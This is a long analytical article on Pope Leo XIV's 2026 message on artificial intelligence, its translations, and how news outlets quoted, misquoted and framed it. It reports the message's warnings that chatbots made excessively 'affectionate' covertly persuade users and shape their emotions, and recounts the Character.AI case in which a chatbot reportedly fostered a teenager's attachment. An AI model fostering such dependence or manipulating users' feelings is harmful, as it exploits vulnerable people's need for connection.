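# Media and Catholic reception of Pope Leo XIV's 2026 message "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"

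## What the message says and what kind of document it is

On 24 January 2026 Pope Leo XIV published *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, a message on artificial intelligence for World Communications Day, the Catholic Church's annual day on the media. The message, about two thousand words long in English, covers social media algorithms, chatbots, AI-made music and writing, deepfakes, the state of journalism, the small number of companies that control AI, and what schools should teach about these subjects.

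Press reports could give readers very different ideas of the message. The Daily Mail, a British tabloid, and OutKick, an American sports and opinion site, turned it into advice about AI girlfriends. Catholic writers treated it as an essay on what a person is. *Leo XIV issues a message for the digital age* (2026), published the same day by the Spanish Catholic site InfoVaticana, focused on human dignity. The United States Conference of Catholic Bishops (USCCB) carried its news agency's story under the headline *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). Leo discusses both chatbots that act like friends and what a person is, but the two kinds of report differ in how much of the text they covered and which part they put first.

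### World Communications Day and the choice of theme

The day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. Its decree on the media, *Inter Mirifica* (1963), asked every diocese to hold a yearly day for teaching Catholics their responsibilities towards the press, film, radio and television, with prayers and a collection. The first was held on 7 May 1967. Paul VI (1967), in *Message of the Holy Father for the World Social Communications Day*, credited the mass media with spreading culture and helping peoples to know one another, then warned that they also press many contradictory appeals on people's minds. He assigned responsibility to media workers, parents, teachers, public authorities and audiences, and praised efforts to train the critical judgment of readers and viewers. Leo's message, for the sixtieth such day, has much the same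 structure.

Most countries celebrate World Communications Day on the Sunday before Pentecost, which in 2026 was 17 May. The Pope customarily releases his message on 24 January to give bishops' conferences and dioceses time to prepare their own material, according to the information sheet *World Communications Day* (2025). That date is the feast of St Francis de Sales, a bishop of Geneva whom Pius XI (1923), in *Heavenly Patron of Writers*, declared the patron saint of all writers. Leo's predecessor Francis had already chosen AI as the subject of the 2024 message, as Wooden (2023) reported in *Pope's communications day message to focus on impact of AI development*.

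The Vatican announced Leo's theme on 29 September 2025. In a press release that day, the Dicastery for Communication (2025), the Vatican department that runs its media, warned of misleading and manipulative content, bias copied from training data, simulated voices and faces, invasions of privacy, weaker critical thinking, and monopoly control of AI systems. It also called for "Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy" in education. Nearly all of this reappears in the January message, some of it almost word for word. Emotional attachment to chatbots is not in the press release, so the part of the message that drew the girlfriend headlines was an addition to the announced programme.

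Leo's own voice and face had already been faked. In May 2025, within two weeks of his election, a fake 36-minute YouTube video showed him praising Ibrahim Traoré, the military ruler of Burkina Faso. Catholic Review's *Vatican warns about fake pope quotes, videos* (2025) cites Vatican News, the Vatican's news service, as saying that the makers took footage of Leo's audience with journalists on 12 May and altered his lips to match an AI-generated speech. By June the news agency AFP had found dozens of YouTube and TikTok pages with hundreds of invented sermons and speeches in English and Spanish, according to The Express Tribune's *TikTok, YouTube rack up views of AI-generated Pope sermons* (2025). One fake drew some 32.9 million views despite its AI label. No video on the Pope's official Instagram page had passed 6 million, according to PTV News's *AI-generated Pope sermons flood video-sharing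 platforms*.

The dicastery told Catholic News Agency that it had reported hundreds of accounts, most of them on YouTube, but that new ones appeared as fast as the platforms removed the old ones. According to Catholic World Report's *Vatican struggles against spread of 'deepfake' images of Pope Leo XIV* (2025), Leo told an interviewer that an acquaintance who had seen AI-generated pictures of him falling down a flight of stairs asked whether he was all right. In the same interview, Leo said that someone had asked his permission to create an artificial pope so that anyone could have a private audience online. He refused, and USCCB's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that a pope is high on the list of people whom an avatar should not represent.

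It is unclear whether the deepfakes of Leo prompted the theme. The dicastery's release refers only in general terms to the simulation of human voices and faces, and Leo does not mention his own case in the message. The connection is natural, though, and Wooden (2025), in *Pope's communications day theme focuses on using media responsibly*, mentions the deepfakes and the theme together in her first sentence.

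### The authority of a papal message

Catholics owe more assent to some papal writings than to others, and a message of this kind ranks near the bottom. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks papal documents by weight in an online guide. It places encyclicals (formal letters, usually on faith and morals) third and messages in the last group, with homilies, audiences and speeches. Adibuah's *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?* also counts "special messages" among a pope's addresses, the most common kind of papal text.

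Definitions *ex cathedra* ("from the chair"), which Catholics hold to be infallible, are at the far end of the scale. In *What Binds Us*, the canon lawyer David P. Long gives four conditions for one: the pope must act as supreme pastor and teacher, address a matter of faith or morals, proclaim the doctrine by a definitive act, and require the whole Church to hold it. Popes have rarely done this; the usual examples are two doctrines about the Virgin Mary, from 1854 and 1950. An encyclical does not normally meet these conditions either. It belongs to a pope's ordinary teaching, but Catholics still treat it as serious teaching.

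*Lumen Gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council's main document on the Church, requires Catholics to give a "religious submission of mind and will" to the pope's ordinary teaching, meaning his authentic teaching when he is not speaking *ex cathedra*. They must judge how much he means to bind them from the character of the document, how often he repeats a doctrine, and his manner of speaking.

The January message carries little weight by the first of these measures. Leo defines no doctrine in it and cites no earlier pope, and its single footnote is to Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop. Long also separates doctrine from prudential judgments, in which a pope applies doctrine to social, scientific or political circumstances. These judgments deserve respect, but they can be revised. Much of the message consists of them. A Catholic can doubt that AI-generated content needs a label without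 contradicting any article of faith, but the belief that God made human beings in his image is binding doctrine whichever document repeats it. Repetition gives the message more weight, because Leo had spoken about AI since the first days of his pontificate and made it the subject of an encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, four months after the message.

### The argument from faces to schools

Leo XIV begins with faces and voices before turning to technology. They make each person recognisable, he writes, and make it possible to encounter someone else. In support, he cites the Greek word for a person, *prósōpon*, which meant "face", that which is before another's gaze, and derives the Latin *persona* from *per-sonare*, to sound through, which he links to the voice. He then writes that God made human beings in his image and wanted them to be his "interlocutors", or partners in a conversation,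 and that God spoke through the prophets and finally in the face and voice of Jesus. For Leo, a human face therefore carries a reflection of God's love, and preserving faces and voices preserves that reflection.

The message does not mention AI until its fourth paragraph. Leo argues that because AI systems simulate voices and faces, as well as wisdom, responsibility, empathy and friendship, they affect relationships between people as well as the supply of information. He concludes, in the sentence that Catholic writers would quote most readily, "The challenge, therefore, is not technological, but anthropological." Leo uses *anthropological* in its theological sense, to refer to what a human being is rather than to the academic study of cultures. The opening ends with a call to take up the opportunities of AI with courage and discernment while keeping its risks in view.

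The first of three titled parts, "Do not renounce your ability to think", starts with social media. Algorithms that maximise engagement are profitable for platforms. Leo says they reward quick emotion and penalise the slower work of understanding. He also says they weaken critical thought and deepen polarisation by sorting people into bubbles of easy agreement and easy outrage. He then turns to people who treat AI as an all-knowing "friend" or an "oracle" for every kind of advice. Despite the word "friend", his worry in this passage is intellectual. People who let a machine think for them, and settle for what Leo calls statistical compilations, risk losing the ability to think themselves.

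Leo applies the same thought to creative work. AI systems increasingly produce texts, music and videos, and he fears that much of the human creative industry could give way to products labelled "Powered by AI". The public would become passive consumers of "unthought thoughts", while masterpieces of art, music and literature would serve as training material for machines. His objection is partly economic and partly religious. He says that anyone who hands imagination over to a machine buries the talents God gave, an allusion to the parable in which a servant hides his master's money in the ground instead of putting it to use.

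The second part, "To be or to pretend to be", contains the passage on chatbots, which Leo discusses in terms of deception. He writes that users scrolling through a feed find it increasingly hard to tell people from bots and "virtual influencers", and that chatbots have proved surprisingly good at covert persuasion because they keep adapting to the individual user. They also simulate a relationship by imitating feelings. Leo grants that this anthropomorphization can be entertaining but says it is also deceptive, especially for the most vulnerable, a group he does not describe further. Because chatbots are excessively "affectionate" and always available, they can become "hidden architects of our emotional states" and enter a person's intimate life.

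Leo next explains why he expects harm to the social, cultural and political fabric as well as to private lives. People learn to relate to others by dealing with how they differ, he argues, but a system that records someone's thoughts and returns them puts the user in a "world of mirrors", where everything is made "in our image and likeness". The phrase comes from the creation story in Genesis and recalls the start of the message, where Leo writes that God made people in his image. Here he applies it to people surrounding themselves with machines made in their own image.

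In the rest of this part, Leo writes that models take on the worldview of their builders and reproduce the prejudices in their data, which can prolong existing inequalities. They can also fabricate "parallel 'realities'" and usurp real faces and voices. They present statistical probability as knowledge, so users get approximations of the truth and sometimes outright delusions. Leo connects this last problem to journalism, where fewer reporters now gather and check facts at the scene. When nobody verifies the sources, disinformation can spread.

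The third part, "A possible alliance", opens with Leo saying that only a handful of companies are behind this "enormous invisible force", and that their founders were recently presented as the creators of the "Person of the Year 2025". He is alluding to *Time* magazine, which in December 2025 gave its annual title to the "Architects of AI". Catalini (2025), in *Time names 'Architects of AI' as its 2025 Person of the Year*, lists the eight people on one of the covers, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of Tesla, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Leo himself had been among the forecast contenders. The official English wording is slightly off, because it makes these people the creators of the Person of the Year, as if the title had gone to the technology, when *Time* had deliberately given it to the people.

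Leo does not name the magazine or any company. He is concerned about an oligopoly, in which a few firms control systems capable of influencing behaviour and "even rewriting human history", including the Church's, without most people noticing. He calls for guiding the technology rather than halting it, and for an alliance between people and their tools based on "responsibility, cooperation and education".

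Under responsibility he addresses one group after another:

- Those who run online platforms should look beyond profit to the common good, with the care they give to their own children's well-being.
- Developers should be open about the design of their models and their moderation systems, so that users can give informed consent.
- Legislators and regulators should protect human dignity. Suitable rules, Leo says, can keep people from forming emotional attachments to chatbots and can curb misleading content.
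- Media companies should not let the contest for a few more seconds of attention override their professional values. They should mark AI-generated content clearly, and the work of journalists and other creators needs protection.

Leo devotes one short paragraph to cooperation, asking the technology industry, lawmakers, universities, artists, journalists and teachers to work together because no sector can steer AI alone. He writes far more about education. He wants media, information and AI literacy taught at every level of schooling, and also to older adults and people on the margins of society, who often feel powerless before rapid change. He wants people to learn to check the sources an AI system gives them, to treat such systems as tools, and to protect their image and voice against fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes. He also wants them to understand how algorithms select what they see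 and how the AI economy makes money. He compares this need to the industrial revolution, which made basic literacy necessary for ordinary people.

### How much of the message concerns attachment to chatbots

The official English text on the Vatican's website has 2,067 words from the greeting to the blessing. This is a hand count that treats hyphenated words as one and omits the title, subheadings, date, signature and footnote. The total would differ somewhat for other versions, such as the translation from Polish that the National Catholic Register printed as *Pope Leo: Digital Innovation Cannot Be at the Expense of Human Dignity*.

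Between 175 and 257 of those words concern emotional attachment to chatbots, depending on how much of the surrounding text is counted. The lower count runs from the sentence on the imitation of human feelings to the end of the paragraph about mirrors, and adds the eleven words on attachment from the later sentence about regulation. The higher count includes all of the two paragraphs containing that passage, with their remarks on bots and persuasion, and the entire sentence on regulation.

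| Part of the message | Words | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence that calls chatbots "affectionate" | 30 | 1.5% |
| The paragraph on AI and creative work | 77 | 3.7% |
| The paragraph on the "handful of companies" | 77 | 3.7% |
| Emotional attachment to chatbots, strict count | 175 | 8.5% |
| Emotional attachment to chatbots, broader count | 257 | 12.4% |
| Education | 342 | 16.5% |
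| Responsibility, cooperation and education together | 728 | 35.2% |

Some rows overlap because the "affectionate" sentence falls within both counts of attachment, and education is one of the three pillars in the last row. Neither count of attachment includes the sentence in which Leo hopes literacy will help people resist the "anthropomorphizing tendencies" of AI. Including it would raise the broader figure to just under 15 percent. Attachment to chatbots is thus a real theme of the message. It gets more than twice the space of creative work or corporate control even on the strict count, and about half the space of education.

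The headline words "girlfriend" and "slop", a pejorative term for mass-produced AI content, do not appear in the message. Leo does not mention romance or loneliness, and he does not address men in particular. The words "man and woman" appear together once, in the sentence about creation, and "young people" appears once, in the passage on education. The only measure he proposes specifically against emotional attachment to chatbots is regulation, a proposal he addresses to legislators.

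## How translations and a Vatican summary shaped the quotations

Many quotations in English-language reports on the January message differ from the official English text, mostly because of translation. Journalists who wrote before the Vatican published its English version had to translate the Italian original themselves or use someone else's translation. But a few outlets also put quotation marks around sentences that Leo did not write in any language. The best known of these began as a headline from the Vatican's news service.

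### What reporters had on 24 January

The Vatican press office published the message in its bulletin for that Saturday. An early copy of the bulletin, the Vatican's *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), lists the Italian text and one translation, into Polish. A later copy with the same number and date also has French, English and German. English-speaking reporters may have expected an English translation from the start. The bulletin for the previous year's message, the Vatican's *Condividete con mitezza la speranza che sta nei vostri cuori* (2025), lists seven translations, including English, though the press office may have added some of those late too.

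Other Catholic outlets also appear to have worked without an official English translation. Independent Catholic News, a British site, reprinted the Vatican News summary with a link to the full message in Italian. The National Catholic Register, an American newspaper, printed the message in an English translation from the Polish rather than the Italian original, which makes sense if Polish was the only translation on the Vatican's site at the time. The editor's note does not make clear who translated it.

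The official English translation followed within about three days. Vatican News' *Safeguarding Human Voices and Faces* (2026), a notice dated 26 January, linked to an English text. By 27 January the official wording also appeared in the short summary above the Catholic News Service report that USCCB carried, but the body of the report has a different translation of the same sentences. In the summary, surrendering imagination to machines "would mean burying the talents we have been given"; in the body, it "means burying the talents we have received". Presumably the reporter translated the Italian first, and someone added the summary once the official version was out.

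There is no sign that the Vatican later revised its English version. The texts in the bulletin and on the Vatican's website have the same wording, including the error "socially responsibility".

In the meantime, readers could find the whole message in English in unofficial versions. InfoVaticana had one on 24 January, which refers to the "budgets" of the AI economy where Leo wrote *presupposti*, "assumptions". The Spanish word *presupuestos* can mean either, so this English text probably came from a Spanish one. The Catholic site Exaudi published another on 25 January, under the title *World Communications Day*, and it too looks like a translation from Spanish. For example, it addresses "news agencies and media outlets", as the Spanish does, where the Italian has media and communication companies.

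Vatican News also published an English summary. A Catholic teachers' blog copied it on 24 January, and that copy has no direct quotations from the message, only paraphrase with phrases such as "the Pope recalls" and "he stresses". On the first day, journalists who read no Italian or Polish therefore had only a paraphrase from the Vatican to quote from. A later copy, on the website of the Catholic bishops of England and Wales, has six passages from Leo XIV in the official English, so Vatican News evidently expanded its summary once it had them. It also changed "safeguarding" to "preserving" in its own paraphrase, to match the official text.

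### Whether someone "made" the chatbots affectionate

The sentence about "affectionate" chatbots was the most quoted in the secular press. CNN built its report around it, and Business Insider, an American business news site, quoted it too. These are the two parts of the sentence that vary most:

| Version | How it describes the chatbots | What they may do |
|---|---|---|
| Italian original | "chatbot resi eccessivamente 'affettuosi'" | "invadere e occupare la sfera dell'intimità delle persone" |
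| Official English text | "chatbots are excessively 'affectionate'" | "invade and occupy our sphere of intimacy" |
| CNN | "chatbots that are made overly 'affectionate'" | "invade and occupy people's intimate spheres" |
| Business Insider | "Overly affectionate chatbots" | "invading and occupying the sphere of people's intimacy" |

The second column matters more. The Italian *resi* comes from *rendere*, to make or render, so Leo is writing about chatbots that someone has made too affectionate. He does not say who, but he almost certainly means the people who design and train them. The official English leaves out that someone made the chatbots this way and presents affection simply as a trait they have.

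In *Pope Leo warns of ‘overly affectionate’ AI chatbots*, CNN's Vatican correspondent, Lamb, keeps the verb "made". The quotation is a little awkward in English but follows the Italian closely. The English report from SIR, the Italian bishops' news agency, also has "made excessively 'affectionate'". In the Vatican bulletin, the French (*rendus*) and Polish (*uczynione*) translations keep the verb, but the German drops it.

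Business Insider's wording is identical to Exaudi's, apart from the quotation marks around "affectionate". The Spanish version, *Custodiar voces y rostros humanos* (León XIV, 2026), has only "chatbots excesivamente 'afectuosos'", with no verb. The most likely explanation is that "made" was lost in the translation from Italian to Spanish, Exaudi translated the Spanish, and Business Insider took its quotation from Exaudi or from the same translation. The Indianapolis radio station WIBC then ran the sentence in Business Insider's form. By then, the quotation marks around "affectionate", which Leo uses to signal that the affection is not real, were also gone.

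The official English also broadens Leo's warning about chatbots. In Italian, he limits it to those made excessively affectionate, and CNN and Business Insider both keep this limit. The official text applies the warning to chatbots in general because of how the translator handled *perché* ("because"). In the Italian, the word links the sentence to the one before: the imitation of human feelings is deceptive because chatbots made too affectionate can become hidden architects of people's emotions. The official translator attached "because" to the affection itself, so in the English, chatbots are affectionate and can become hidden architects for that reason.

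A few lines later, Leo writes of AI systems "addestrate" (trained) to catalogue people's thoughts and build a world of mirrors around them. The official English similarly drops the word "trained" and has systems that simply "catalog our thoughts". More seriously, the same sentence warns of what happens when "we substitute relationships with others for AI systems", which strictly means that people give up AI and turn to each other, the reverse of what Leo wrote. Few readers will have taken it that way, because the context makes his meaning obvious, but the unofficial translations by InfoVaticana and Exaudi get it right.

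The missing "made" doesn't matter very much to someone who reads the whole message in English, because the next sentence mentions technology that "exploits our need for relationships" and Leo later asks developers to be open about their design principles. But most people who read the "affectionate" sentence saw it alone, in a news story. For them the omission matters more, because "made" points to a design decision that a company could reverse or a regulator could forbid, and without that word the natural response is to tell users to be careful.

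The official English text is therefore an imperfect standard for checking quotations. CNN's version doesn't match it word for word but is closer to what Leo wrote.

The translation from Polish went wrong in a different way. The Polish translator chose *afektowanymi*, which normally describes someone mannered or artificial, so the National Catholic Register's English has chatbots "made excessively 'affected'". This keeps the verb but loses the warmth, and with it the reason anyone might grow attached to such a machine. In the passage on creative work, "unthought thoughts" became "ill-conceived ideas", which implies that somebody thought badly, when Leo's complaint is that nobody has done the thinking.

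The official English translation is also weak in the same parts of the message. It describes AI products as "without ownership or love", but *paternità* here means "authorship", which is how Catholic News Service translated it. It renders *allucinazioni* as "outright delusions" instead of "hallucinations", the usual term for false information that an AI system presents as fact.

### A headline that became a quotation

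Vatican News headlined its summary "Pope Leo: Technology must serve the human person, not replace it". The headline had no quotation marks. In English headlines, a name followed by a colon can introduce either a paraphrase or a quotation. The summary's first sentence makes the same point as the headline in other words, without quoting anyone.

By 26 January the line looked more like a quotation from Leo. The headline of the Mercy International Association's *Technology must serve the human person, not replace it* (2026) put his name after the sentence, where the speaker of a quotation is usually named. The Daily Mail and OutKick, which had covered the message as a story about AI girlfriends, quoted the line as the Pope's own words.

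The quotation is not in the official English text, and nothing in the Italian would translate into it. Leo XIV does call AI systems "powerful tools at our service" and wants people to treat them as tools. He also fears that machine-made products will replace much of the creative industry. The Dicastery for Communication's *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025), released four months earlier, comes about as close. It states that such tools "cannot replace the uniquely human capacities" for empathy, ethics and moral responsibility.

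The headline is a fair summary of Leo's views, but it is a false quotation. It places the duty on technology, whereas Leo places it on people, including platform executives, programmers, legislators and teachers. It is also bland, and general enough to fit almost any story about AI, including one about AI girlfriends.

Other headlines were closer to the text. The teachers' blog lists an Italian headline below its copy of the English summary that ends "L'IA sia alleata, non oracolo" ("AI should be an ally, not an oracle"). Leo uses both nouns in the message.

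The Daily Mail also attributes to Leo the phrase "God's imprint on each human being", which is not in the official English text either. In that text, Leo writes that God "imprinted on our faces a reflection of divine love", and he calls this reflection a "mark", or in Italian a seal. Vatican News paraphrased him as saying that safeguarding faces and voices means protecting "the divine imprint present in each person". The Daily Mail's phrase is much closer to this paraphrase than to the message, so the newspaper probably reworded the paraphrase, although the phrase could also come from another translation. It preserves Leo's argument that every person bears God's mark, but leaves out the face, where he says God put it.

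Catholic papers made the same kind of mistake. Catholic News Service opened its report with the paraphrase that humanity must not let technology "obscure, exploit or suppress" human voices, needs, knowledge and several other things. The Sunday Examiner's *Communication should be real faces and voices not AI, pope says* (2026), from Hong Kong's Catholic weekly, shortened the list, changed "obscure" to "overshadow" and quoted the result as the words of the message. The altered sentence is also a reasonable summary of what Leo thinks.

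### Quotations that change the meaning

The most serious misquotation is in an Italian Catholic outlet, La Nuova Bussola Quotidiana. Its 27 January article *Leone XIV mette in guardia sull’IA che erode l’amore autentico* (Ciacci, 2026) says that Leo harshly criticises chatbots used for emotional support and calls them "intimità digitale che erode la capacità umana di amore autentico" (digital intimacy that erodes the human capacity for authentic love). The phrase is not in the Italian original, the official English translation or either version of the Vatican News summary.

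In the message, Leo uses the Italian words for intimacy, eroding and love in separate places, and he never says that chatbots destroy the ability to love. He writes about erosion to describe the loss of cognitive, emotional and communicative abilities in people who let a machine think for them. Intimacy comes up in the "affectionate" sentence and again in connection with deepfakes. Love appears mostly as God's love, reflected in the human face, and once as something AI products lack.

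The origin of the phrase is unclear, but another quotation in the article suggests how Ciacci worked. He quotes Leo as saying that AI systems alter the "dimensioni essenziali della comunicazione umana", a literal translation of "essential dimensions of human communication". The English phrase is a Vatican News paraphrase, and the article links to the summary that contains it. The Italian journalist therefore translated an English paraphrase of Leo's message back into Italian and presented it as the original, although the Italian text had been online for three days. He also gives the message the wrong title, *Preservare voci e volti umani nell'era dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Leo's Italian title uses *Custodire* instead of *Preservare* and doesn't mention artificial intelligence.

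The wrong title and the back-translation are careless but change little. The phrase about authentic love matters more because the article depends on it. The headline comes from it, and Ciacci later repeats it in slightly altered form to assure readers that the Pope is not exaggerating. A reader would conclude that Leo had issued a judgment on romantic and emotional life with AI, when he had written a few sentences about attachment in a much wider text.

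IBTimes UK, a British news site, used words from the official English but changed their meaning. *Pope Leo XIV Warns AI Lovers Will 'Invade And Occupy' Human Intimacy* has him predict that "cyber partners" are going to "invade and occupy our sphere of intimacy". The site's explanation is that such partners are "excessively affectionate" and never out of reach. The second and third quotations come from one sentence of the message, but the site reversed their order and gave them a new subject. Leo was writing about chatbots, which need not be anyone's partner. He also wrote that they "can" become hidden architects of emotional states and so invade intimacy. The site presented this possible harm as certain and left out how it would come about, through the gradual shaping of a person's feelings.

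WIBC inaccurately paraphrased Leo as wanting safeguards to keep people from forming "emotional, deceptive, or manipulative relationships" with chatbots. In the message, Leo calls for regulation for two separate purposes, to protect people from emotional attachment to chatbots and to curb "false, manipulative or misleading content". WIBC applied the description of content to relationships, so its paraphrase covers only companionship and omits disinformation.

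### Wrong dates and wrong genres

Business Insider and WIBC also placed World Communications Day on Saturday 24 January, the day Leo released the message, instead of 17 May. CNN and Catholic News Service gave the correct date. The mistake is easy to make and doesn't affect Leo's argument. At worst, a parish that relied on these reports would think it had missed the day.

Reporters were just as imprecise about the type of text, though their wording doesn't mislead anyone about its content. IBTimes UK's *Pope Leo XIV Fears Our Love for AI Will Leave Us Starving* calls it a "comprehensive new essay", and a French headline on the teachers' blog calls it a manifesto. Catholic News Service used "said", which is normal in newspapers but can suggest that Leo gave a speech, when he had published a written message.

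Labels that overstate the text's authority are more misleading. IBTimes UK has the Holy See "declare" that replacing human connections with algorithms threatens relationships, as though the Vatican had issued a ruling. Ciacci sees the message as a turning point in how the Church's teaching authority approaches technology. That overstates the importance of such a low-ranking document, and Francis had already devoted the 2024 message to AI.

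## CNN and the warning about affectionate chatbots

Christopher Lamb's CNN report is headlined "Pope Leo warns of 'overly affectionate' AI chatbots". It opens with Lamb's own warning to beware of a chatbot that becomes more than a friend "or worse, an emotional crutch". Lamb then writes that Leo wants regulation to keep people from forming serious emotional bonds with their "AI companions", meaning chatbots used as friends, confidants or partners. The message itself does not use the words "crutch" or "companion".

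KTVZ, a local television station in Oregon, and the news site Egypt Independent reprinted Lamb's CNN article under the same headline. Catholic Online's *Pope Leo XIV Warns That Affectionate AI Chatbots Threaten Human Dignity* cites CNN rather than the Vatican for the "affectionate" sentence.

### What the headline leaves out

The article runs to about 440 words, roughly a third of them about emotional attachment to chatbots. After the opening, Lamb mentions in one sentence the risk that AI will dilute human creativity and decision-making. He then quotes Leo on how hard it has become to tell people from bots, followed by the "affectionate" sentence, in a translation that differs from the official English. The next two paragraphs describe the X account Leo had as a bishop and cardinal, what looks like a smart watch he wears, and his early decision to make AI a focus of his papacy. Lamb mentions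 Megan Garcia, whose son died after using a chatbot, and quotes Leo on regulation only after these paragraphs.

Most of the rest of the article is about journalism and corporate power, and it is nearly as long as the material on attachment. Lamb reports that Leo wants a clear distinction between AI-generated content and work by people. He quotes Leo on protecting the authorship of journalists and includes his appeal to media companies not to betray their professional values for a few more seconds of attention. The longest paragraph is about the "handful of companies" behind AI and their power to shape behaviour and rewrite history. Lamb also gets the reference to *Time* right, unlike the official English text.

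The headline is therefore much narrower than the article. The Pope's criticism of the concentration of power in the AI industry and his request for labels on AI-generated content appear only after the first paragraph. Lamb does not mention the message's discussion of education or its opening argument about faces and voices.

### Megan Garcia and the Character.AI lawsuits

The sentence about chatbots recalled a story already familiar to American news organisations. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. For nearly ten months he had used Character.AI, a service for creating and talking to chatbot characters, and had grown attached to one of them. Clerical Whispers' *Pope Leo XIV Meets Catholic Mother Who Lost Son* (2025), a repost of a National Catholic Register report, quotes his mother, Garcia, as saying that "in his 14-year-old mind, he was in love".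 She also said that the chatbot had asked him to promise not to love any other girl. Anyone who had followed the case would have thought of it on reading Leo's word "affectionate".

In Crisis Magazine's *A Grieving Mother's Call to Action*, Garcia, who campaigns for safer chatbots, describes returning to the Church with the help of a priest, Father Baggot. She writes that he taught her about AI and gave her spiritual direction in the months before a Mass for her son at St Peter's. She told her story to the US Senate on 16 September 2025, according to Rome Reports' *Mother of teen urged to suicide by AI bot finds strength* (2025). On 7 November she spoke at an AI conference in Rome to which Leo had sent a message. Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025) reports that an MIT researcher there nearly broke down as he recounted what had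 happened to her.

She met Leo later that month at an audience for people attending another conference, this one on the dignity of children and adolescents in the age of AI. She held a small picture of Sewell and asked the Pope to remember to pray for him. Leo "has been paying attention," she said afterwards in the interview that Clerical Whispers reposted.

Leo's speech to the conference covered much more than chatbots. Catholic News Service's *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that algorithms can manipulate children's decisions and preferences. He asked governments to update data protection laws, and parents and teachers to learn about the risks and supervise what children do online. But the meeting with Garcia linked him to the danger of chatbots in particular. Hale's early December newsletter article, *Pope Leo Confronts AI That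 Lured Teen to Suicide* (2025), presented her story as a call to action for the Pope.

Garcia sued Character.AI in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, and other families followed. In October 2025 two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, introduced a bill to bar minors from AI companion platforms, and Character.AI announced that it would shut out users under 18 starting 25 November. On 7 January 2026, seventeen days before Leo published his message, a court filing showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its two founders and Google.

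Duffy covered the settlement for CNN in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reporting that the defendants had settled four other cases too. The agreement was not yet final. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, describes it as a settlement "in principle", and JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) explains that the court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or reopen it. So when the message came out, Lamb could refer to a case his network had just reported and a victim's mother whom the Pope had met.

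Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 protection on 12 October 2026, nine months too late to affect the coverage. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were probably only part of the trouble, since Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had debts of more than $50 million and attributed its failure to high development costs.

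The bankruptcy did not close the service either. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the platform on 2 December with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and will keep it running. Disney is to pay $20 million for other assets, including a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property.

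### How other general outlets reported the message

Business Insider and the gaming and internet culture site Dexerto also led with chatbots. Dexerto's article, *Pope Leo XIV warns AI chatbots & virtual influencers threaten to replace* (Glaze, 2026), put the danger to "real relationships" in its headline. Before discussing the message, Glaze mentions a man who proposed to a chatbot although he had a girlfriend and children, and a woman who got "engaged" to a character she had made with ChatGPT. Neither story comes from Leo. Glaze also emphasizes "virtual influencers", a term Leo uses once, in a sentence about not knowing who is real online.

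IBTimes UK includes the same two engagements in the same place and follows Dexerto's order almost point by point. Both articles begin their account of AI in daily life with social media, office software and billboards. One was probably a rewrite of the other, so they shouldn't count as two independent readings of the message. The IBTimes UK headline goes further than Dexerto's by referring to "our love for AI", which Leo never mentions.

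The Christian Post, an American evangelical news site, was more restrained. Blair (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV warns against unchecked use of AI, overly 'affectionate' chatbots*, mentions chatbots second in the headline and quotes the "affectionate" sentence only after long quotations on thinking and creative work. His translation appears to be the same unofficial one that Business Insider used. A short summary above the article is labeled as written by an AI tool and checked by an editor. Leo asks media companies to use this kind of label, though Blair does not report that request.

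Blair ends by citing the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had told the World Economic Forum in Davos a few days earlier that AI is an agent and not just another tool. Blair presents this as a warning similar to Leo's, but Leo and Harari disagree about whether AI is a tool. Leo hopes that education will teach people to treat AI systems as tools.

The Malay Mail, a Malaysian newspaper, carried a very different story on 25 January, which the French news agency AFP had issued the day before as *Pope warns against risks of AI algorithms* (2026). It opens with Leo's fears that AI could usurp human identities and relationships, influence public opinion and deepen polarisation, and it never mentions chatbots.

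AFP also uses different background material from Lamb. Instead of Garcia, it mentions the fake picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket, the AI-generated images that Donald Trump has posted, and Leo's criticism of military AI. Oddly, it leaves out the many fake sermons attributed to Leo that it had found the year before.

AFP selected more broadly, but its quotations were no more accurate. It quotes Leo as saying that the challenge "is a matter of protecting human identity and authentic relationships". In the official English text, the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", and AFP's phrase appears nowhere. The agency may have taken it from a paraphrase, since the official translation was not yet out. AFP put an ellipsis after "The challenge" to show that it had cut something, but the Malay Mail's copy has a dash there, so its readers could not tell that anything was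 missing.

The table compares five of the reports on four subjects that Leo covers:

| Report | Attachment to chatbots | Regulation | Education | The few companies behind AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamb, CNN | Headline and opening | Yes, with Leo's sentence in full | No | Yes |
| Blair, Christian Post | Second in the headline | No | No | Yes |
| Glaze, Dexerto | Headline and opening | No | Yes | No |
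| IBTimes UK | Headline and opening | No | Yes | No |
| AFP | No | A mention of "effective governance" | Yes | Yes |

Lamb's CNN article compares better with the other four than its headline suggests. It is the only one of the five to report that Leo wants legislators to act on emotional attachment, but it includes less about education than a gaming site's article.

### How far the message supports CNN's angle

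Leo warns about affectionate chatbots, and in his sentence on regulation he mentions emotional attachment before false content. Lamb mentions only attachment in his opening, but he later quotes the whole sentence, so his readers can see that Leo had both in mind. The September announcement of the theme also had not mentioned affectionate chatbots, so a reporter looking for news had good reason to focus on them.

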